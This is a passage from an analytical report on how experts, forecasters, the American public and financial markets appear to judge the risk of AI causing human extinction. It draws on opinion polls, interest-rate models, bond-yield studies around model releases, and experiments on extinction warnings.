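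The superforecasters' better scores are some reason to favour the lower estimates, but not a strong one. Hadshar notes that they outscored experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The scoring method also measures knowledge of what other people think, so it can't detect an error that everyone shares, such as the one both groups made about AI progress.

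AI models may soon make forecasts cheaper, but they face the same problem. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of question. In September 2026 the institute launched a public dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The dashboard can show when the models' estimates change, but their record on ordinary questions is little evidence that they are right about extinction.

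## Opinion polls on extinction

Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, pollsters seldom ask the public for a probability. They usually ask how concerned people are about extinction, how likely they think it is, or how it compares with other problems. The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from 4% to 73%, depending on the question.

The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Politico poll earlier that month found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the spring, the polling company YouGov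 (2026) had found that 45% were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

Other pollsters asked whether extinction was likely. In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a much lower figure from a poll by The Argument, an American magazine. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked how likely extinction was within a set number of years. It also asked which threat was most likely to cause extinction, while YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes from a list.

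| Poll | Dates and sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 2026, Americans | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025, Americans | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
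| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities | 14 April 2023, 2,444 adults | AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens | AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
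| The Argument, in Jain | As above | AI among the two most important issues | 6% |
| Rethink Priorities | As above | AI the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

### What "concerned" means

People who say they are concerned about extinction may expect it, or they may be worried by even a small chance of something so terrible. Widespread concern is therefore compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the median member of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%.

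People can also think a cause of extinction is likely without being concerned about it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI the two figures were almost the same, at 44% and 46%.

Quinnipiac's question is also much easier to agree with than YouGov's. Someone confident that humanity will survive can still be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten it, whereas YouGov asks about AI actually ending the human race. YouGov's spring poll also had more people who gave no clear answer, 18% compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Leaving them out raises YouGov's 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's 73% to 74%. The remaining gap of about 20 points must come from some mix of the wording, the months between the polls and the people each pollster reached.

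Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure fear of an AI takeover either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. So at least 40% of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not worry more about autonomous AI than about misuse.

YouGov found much more concern about some less extreme outcomes. While 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 63% about misleading fake video and audio. A decline of oversight could include disempowerment, but also ordinary changes such as a bank letting software reject loan applications, so the 57% doesn't measure how many people fear a permanent loss of control.

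Headlines can exaggerate moderate answers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, but that poll's majority included people who saw only a moderate risk, which is far from being terrified. In YouGov's spring survey, where people could choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and only 23% chose "scared", though some people may have become more frightened by September.

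### Likelihood, with and without a deadline

The two polls on whether extinction or destruction was likely also had different results, with 53% in one and 27% in the other. People might take "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of civilisation, while "go extinct" is harder to read loosely. Yahoo and YouGov also polled Americans in general, while The Argument polled registered voters, but that difference alone probably didn't double the figure.

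Answers also depend on the time frame. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% thought so for the next ten. In the same month, a YouGov poll that gave no time limit found that 44% of people thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The time limit may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 22%, because "somewhat likely" and "moderately likely" mean different things. That problem doesn't affect the drop from 22% to 9%, since both figures come from the same scale.

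Naming a cause seems to make extinction more worrying. Before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked its 1,000 respondents how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% said they were concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because nuclear weapons are only one way for humanity to end. YouGov attributes the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed possibility seems more likely than the broader one that contains it. The AI researchers' answers about loss of control showed the same pattern.

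A later poll has the same oddity. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone a month later. The difference could be chance, but nuclear weapons are a technology too, and two-thirds of Americans had been concerned about them in 2023. Perhaps people answering a survey about phones and social media did not think of nuclear weapons. Either way, a poll that asks only about AI probably makes it seem more prominent in people's minds than it is.

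Some people may also be expressing a mood when they call something likely. In the April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans and 30% of adults under 30 said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with odds and examples is another reason not to take such answers literally.

### Where AI ranks among other threats

People choose AI much less often when they have to compare it with other threats. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid or meteor. Robots or AI came fifth with 16%. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that AI ranked below the four other specific threats it asked about.

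A ranking shows only which threats people think are more likely than others. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to survive can still pick three causes, and someone terrified of AI may think nuclear war is even more dangerous. People may also rank familiar threats higher. The public ranked asteroids above AI, but even the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who were sceptical about AI, thought it was nearly 90 times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as all natural causes together. However, YouGov's question had no deadline, and asteroids are a more serious threat over millions of years than over one century.

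### Why so few voters make it a priority

The Argument's poll is the most useful for comparing belief with political priority because the same people answered both questions. In it, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and a quarter of voters thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who both thought extinction likely and prioritised AI. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore prioritised AI, compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether voters prioritised it.

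Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Someone struggling to pay rent can care a great deal about extinction and still name two other issues, especially if extinction seems distant or they don't know what a politician could do about it. But if a quarter of voters sincerely expected AI to kill their children, more of them would presumably put it in their top two, so many of them probably don't hold the belief firmly.

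In a discussion of the results, Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared the issue to abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little idea of how much the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections, and opinion then moved quickly. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would become a leading issue only after a crisis. The comparison is plausible for job losses or a major accident but not for extinction, because no voters would be left to respond.

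### Three years of the same question

YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race often enough to show a trend. It first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, and 46% were concerned. Critics suggested that earlier questions in the poll, about AI overtaking human intelligence and a pause in AI development, might have frightened people. A week later YouGov removed the first of these questions, moved the second to the end and added the option of answering that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again 46% were concerned, which suggests that the order of the questions had not mattered much.

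Concern then fell to 43% in YouGov's November 2023 poll. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey with the same wording a year later, very probably from the same series. YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. By spring 2026 the figure was 45%, almost exactly where it had started.

Not all of these movements are meaningful. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly 3.8 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is

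√(3.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.4 points.

The rise from 36% to 45% is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be. Americans were about as concerned about extinction in spring 2026 as they had been in 2023, even though AI had improved enormously.

The overall figure stayed steady, but concern fell sharply among the young and rose sharply among the old. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. Each age group contained a few hundred people at most, but chance alone wouldn't erase a 30-point gap.

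People who know more about AI or use it more do not seem to be less afraid of it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the survey that MarketingProfs reports, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. These figures don't show that using or learning about AI causes worry. Age could be a factor, for example, since in 2023 the young were also more worried about human extinction in general.

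### The gap between liberals and conservatives

Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally likely to fear extinction from AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

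Much of this seems to have happened recently. Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI, although that measure combined many worries. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of 362 and 309 people. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. These party figures are not directly comparable with the September figures by ideology, because many Democrats are not liberals. The ideological gap in spring may already have been wider than the party gap.

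Trust in AI was also shifting before September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident. A Republican president took office in between, and people may trust a technology more when their own party is in power. None of these polls tests that explanation.

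The choice of question can even reverse the gap. In August 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction, by 18% to 12%. Republicans may not have feared AI more, though, because people could choose only three causes, and 56% of Democrats chose climate change as one of them, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Democrats and Republicans also differ much less on what to do about AI. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so people can trust AI more than their political opponents do and still want the government to control it.

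### Whether the September 2026 warnings changed opinion

YouGov's 45% in spring and Quinnipiac's 73% in September are answers to very different questions, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of AI researchers' warnings that month. The Politico poll cannot measure that effect either, nor can CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a much less severe outcome than killing everyone. A single poll taken after the warnings can show what people thought then, but measuring a change requires asking the same question before and after.

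Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about daily life rather than extinction. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure was up 11 points from the previous April, so the rise came before the warnings. This is only weak evidence that fear of extinction stayed the same, because hearing that AI might end humanity would not necessarily change how people expect it to affect their daily lives.

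Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, shortly after the warnings, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Those risks range from job losses to cyberattacks, so growing concern about them doesn't necessarily mean growing fear of extinction.

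YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives does use the extinction question, but it compares September 2026 with 2023. It is good evidence that liberals became more worried over those three years, but poor evidence of when. The warnings may well have helped make more Americans fear extinction, but the polls don't establish that.

### Slowing down or stopping AI

Americans agree more on the pace of AI development than on whether AI will cause human extinction. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The second option is milder than a permanent ban, because development could resume after the evaluation. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

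Some people who don't fear extinction still support caution. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 25% were not concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 11% must have held both views. People have other reasons to want safety standards, and 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

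In April 2023, YouGov tested whether this support depends on how the question is worded. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in some AI development. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause without mentioning the letter, 57% supported it. Support was 61% among people who read about the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% among people who also read its critics' arguments. Only about a third of the 1,000 respondents saw each version, so these differences are well within the margin of error.

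The original poll, a few days earlier, had used the same description of the letter and found 69% support. The gap between the two polls was larger than any YouGov produced by changing the wording. The later respondents had just answered a series of questions about human extinction, which should have raised support if thinking about extinction made people much keener on a pause. Support was lower instead, perhaps because the news about the letter had faded or because the two samples differed.

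### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September 2026 whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. People who call it realistic may mean only that it could happen, so the answers would not be comparable with American answers about concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after that month's warnings, covers AI's effects more broadly.

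Most other countries seem to have no regular polling on extinction from AI. The most important gap is China, whose companies build many of the world's leading models. Americans' answers are a poor guide to Chinese opinion, since even within the United States the figures depend heavily on age, politics and the wording of the question.

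## How much change people expect from AI, and whether they act on it

Few voters who think AI will probably end humanity make it a political priority, so people may not act on their other expectations about AI either. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most people in a 32-country survey expect it to affect their daily lives more within three to five years. Pollsters seldom ask how large people expect these changes to be. Interest rates might offer a clue, because people who expected AI to end the world or make everyone rich would have less reason to save.

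### Jobs

Between 70% and 80% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share is rising. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Gallup's survey with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and a March Quinnipiac University poll had similar results.

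| Poll | Period asked about | Expect fewer jobs | Earlier figure | Youngest adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | None given | 70% | 56% (April 2025) | 81% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Next 10 years | 79% | 73% (2025) | 75% |
| McClain and Park, June 2026 | Next 20 years | 71% | 64% (2024) | 73% |

More people expect job losses within 10 years than within 20, which looks odd. The 14% of people in the Pew survey who were not sure may partly explain this, since leaving them out raises Pew's figure to about 83%. People may also pay little attention to the period a question mentions.

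These questions don't measure how many jobs people expect AI to eliminate. Someone who expects 2% fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects almost no work left for people. The polls therefore can't show how many Americans expect a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February and March, 29% of adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. That is about 41% of working adults, which is higher than Quinnipiac's figure, possibly because the question also mentioned lost hours.

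People can reasonably expect widespread job losses and still feel secure in their own jobs. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four-fifths of workers would be right to think they would keep theirs. But people who expect only others to lose their jobs have little reason to retrain or save more.

The polls differ on which age group is the most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's poll it was the youngest adults, while in Gallup's survey people aged 45 to 59 were more pessimistic, at 84%. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. The polls are more consistent in showing that young people have become more pessimistic. The share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose by 13 points in a year in Gallup's surveys and by 12 points in two years in Pew's.

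### Daily life, and whether people welcome the change

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that across 32 countries, an average of 54% of people thought products and services using AI had changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected AI to have a greater impact on their daily lives over a similar period ahead. A greater impact could still be modest, such as having a phone that translates conversations well.

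People in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to be excited about it. People in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across all the countries, about as many people were excited as nervous, and many were both.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21% of Americans thought AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot, and 17% thought it did not affect them at all. These figures had hardly changed in a year. But 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. YouGov (2026) found in a poll for The Economist that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 1% too slowly.

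Americans who take a side mostly expect AI to do more harm than good, but the size of the majority depends on whether the poll offers a middle option. Gallup offered one, and 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39% said more harm, up from 31% in 2025, and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac asked about daily life in March without a middle option, and 55% said more harm and 34% more good.

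The Annenberg surveys covered the effects people expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. People were optimistic about only one, medical research, where 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. For jobs, 12% expected a positive effect and 58% a negative one, and for privacy the figures were 6% and 69%. For the United States as a whole, 18% expected a positive effect and 39% a negative one. Among people who used AI often, 29% expected a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it.

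Young Americans have changed their minds the most. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. From 2023 to 2026, their concern about AI ending the human race fell sharply. The two trends come from different pollsters, but they suggest that young people's growing dislike of AI has more to do with work and everyday life than with extinction.

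### Answers that sit badly together

People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely.

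The predictions don't strictly contradict each other, since people could lose control of many AI systems that were each no more intelligent than a person, but probably few respondents had that in mind. A simpler explanation is that most people who rated either prediction as likely chose "somewhat likely", and someone who thinks the odds are about even might say that about both. The results also include no "not sure" answers, so people with no real opinion may have had to pick a side.

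At least 13% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change and also likely to destroy humanity. That combination is more coherent, because AI could help solve those problems before destroying humanity. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2025), a University of Wisconsin survey about the use of AI in science and technology, found that 70% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, and a powerful technology could easily produce both.

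The Yahoo/YouGov poll shows another pattern like the one for jobs. Forty-seven percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, but only 32% expected that for their own lives. An event that destroyed humanity would harm everyone alive at the time. Some people may expect the harm to come after they die, but many probably think of "humanity" as other people.

### What interest rates could reveal

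In a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at the bond market instead, because financial markets are often good at combining what many investors know. They developed the idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which considers two extreme outcomes. Either AI causes human extinction, or it remains aligned with human values and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They argued that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected either outcome.

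A lender gives up money now in return for more later. People who expect extinction have less reason to lend, because they may not be alive to spend the money. People who expect to become much richer also have less reason to lend, because an extra $100 will matter less to them by then. Both groups would want to save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer a higher interest rate to attract lenders.

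In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *g*.

Here *ρ* is impatience (the extra return people want just for waiting a year), *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 4%. If people instead expect growth of 10% and no extinction, the rate is 11%.

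More general versions multiply *g* by a number that reflects how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If that number is 2, growth of 10% adds 20 percentage points to the rate instead of 10.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth raised long-term real rates. But those data come from ordinary economies, so they can't show directly what would happen if people expected growth of 30%.

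When they published their post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. They didn't use share prices as the main test because the theory doesn't clearly predict whether prices would rise or fall. Faster growth could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. A boom in AI shares is therefore weak evidence that investors expect a transformation.

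### What low interest rates can't rule out

The argument is strongest against the idea that investors confidently expect explosive growth soon. It is much weaker evidence about a moderate risk of extinction. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate, and even a 10% risk within ten years would add only about one point. Inflation worries, government borrowing and central bank decisions can also move rates, so an effect that small would be hard to identify.

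Rates could also be low even if investors see a substantial minority chance of explosive growth. Suppose they see a 25% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% twenty years from now, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. The simplest version of the theory would put the 30-year rate at about 3.5%, only half a percentage point above the usual 3%. If investors were certain of the jump, the rate would be about 5.7%. The effect of a 25% chance is small because a bond is most useful to its owner if growth stays slow, so investors care most about its value in that case.

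Traders have less incentive to correct market prices that don't reflect coming extinction than prices that don't reflect coming growth. An investor who correctly foresees rapid growth can profit when it arrives, but one who correctly foresees extinction can profit only if other investors come to agree beforehand.

Other objections concern the kind of growth AI would bring. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that an extra dollar would matter less in the future if growth mainly made existing goods more plentiful. But if AI led to something entirely new, such as a treatment that added twenty years to life, people might want to save as much as possible to pay for it.

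Who gains from growth also matters. The formula treats everyone as one average person who becomes richer as the economy grows. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI expects to become poorer, so they have good reason to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model allows people's circumstances to differ. In the model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

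An earlier model by the same economist, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), instead predicts that interest rates will rise well before any breakthrough. It assumes that people have a strategic reason to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. The two models show that the predicted effect on interest rates depends heavily on who is likely to benefit from AI. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against a widely shared economic boom, but weaker evidence against a transformation that leaves many people worse off.

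### How bond yields move when new models come out

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. They collected 18 major model releases from 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. If investors take transformative AI seriously, a new model should sometimes change their expectations and therefore the yields on long-term government bonds (the returns investors get for holding them).

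Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. The fall began about a week before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already seen the models. Yields on corporate bonds and inflation-linked government bonds fell similarly.

To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For 30-year government bonds, random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one about 2.5% of the time. Over the shorter period from five trading days before a release to five after, the figure was about 12%, so the result depends partly on the period chosen. The falls did not coincide with central bank meetings, inflation reports or several other regular events that move bond prices.

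The result still has weaknesses. Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so one large fall in yields for an unrelated reason could count three times. The periods around the random dates can overlap too, so the test partly allows for this. Yields also moved by ordinary amounts around releases, but more often downwards, which Andrews and Farboodi had not expected.

According to the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. In the model Andrews and Farboodi used, the average release had the same effect as a fall of about 0.13 percentage points in the yearly probability of "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (growth so extreme that nobody lacks anything). Savings become useless in both cases, so researchers using this model can't tell from bond yields whether investors have become less afraid of extinction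 or less hopeful about bliss.

Yields may have fallen because new models disappointed investors, but later evidence makes that less likely. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, extended the study to 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields still fell, mainly around releases when a crowdsourced forecast shifted toward faster AI progress. If investors agreed with the forecast, the simplest theory predicts that yields would rise, unless faster progress made investors expect slower growth or less danger.

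The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that lower growth expectations may not fully explain falling yields. For example, faster growth could make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer and lower their yields. Falling yields would also fit Maresca's 2026 model, in which AI increases growth but lowers interest rates. The evidence suggests that investors pay attention to AI progress, but it doesn't show what they expect AI to do.

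### Why people may not act on what they expect

There seems to be little good evidence on whether people save less, choose different degrees or change careers because they expect AI to transform the world. Chow and colleagues cite research linking mortality to saving, but it deals with ordinary deaths. A parent who expects to die may save for their children, but human extinction would leave nobody to inherit the savings.

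People who sincerely expect AI to change their lives may not visibly change their behaviour, because their beliefs can justify opposite actions. Someone who expects to lose their job should save more, while someone who expects extinction or unlimited wealth should save less. A person who thinks all three are possible may reasonably carry on as before. Career choices are also hard, because a student who expects AI to take most office jobs still has to guess which other jobs will last.

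A moderate risk of extinction also justifies only a modest change. Suppose someone is dividing a sum of money between spending now and retirement, and would split it evenly if humanity were certain to survive. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives until they retire. On the same assumptions as the simplest interest-rate formula, and leaving impatience aside, the share they should save is

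*p*/(1 + *p*).

If someone sees a 20% chance of extinction, *p* is 0.8 and they should save 44% instead of 50%. Few observers would notice the difference. Someone who stopped saving altogether would face a miserable old age if humanity survived. A person who put the chance of extinction at 95% should save only about 5%, so saving half would be much harder to reconcile with that belief.

A person who thinks AI will harm society can't prevent this by giving up a chatbot, and may fall behind colleagues who keep using one. That may explain Quinnipiac's finding that the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in a year, even as more of them expected it to do harm.

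People may be more willing to act on local harms. Between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, opposition to building new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's poll, opponents of a local data centre most often cited electricity costs, followed by water use.

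## Experiments on how extinction warnings affect people

Researchers use experiments to test whether extinction warnings change people's minds, because polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of everything else in the news. They can show a warning to some people and not others, or question the same people before and after they hear one. In the largest experiments, reading about existential risk slightly raised people's estimates of the harm AI could do to humanity, and didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Other tests suggest that messages about extinction are a poor way to get people to act.

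### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 American and British participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

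The existential headlines had a modest effect. They raised the average rating of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by a point. Participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

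If the headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the third and largest experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The simple average of the second and third results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a slight distraction is possible but a large one looks unlikely.

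Participants can also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas in practice the two compete for limited newspaper space and legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which would force a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites research showing that policymakers and the public did not ignore current harms as interest in existential risk grew. That is somewhat reassuring, though nobody knows how much attention those harms would have had otherwise. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically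 come at the expense of present ones.

### An hour with the full argument

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at a Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book heard the argument that AI will cause human extinction in much more detail than five headlines can give. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

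In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. They used AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

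The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
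| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with about the same estimates, and the newcomers tended to leave with higher ones than the experts. If the experts had already taken the arguments into account, they should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect of a first encounter may fade, or people who read further may also find good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may also be unusually worried to begin with. The result for experts is very uncertain because it depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

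The event had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study. Some attendees may have felt they were supposed to give a higher number the second time, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the rise among the 89 who answered both overstates the effect on the whole audience.

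The event still seems by far the most likely reason that 29 people's answers rose in about an hour. The study is good evidence that the argument can persuade some interested people, at least for an evening, but the result may not apply to the general public, few of whom would have come.

The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little about the subject before.

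### Readings that changed little

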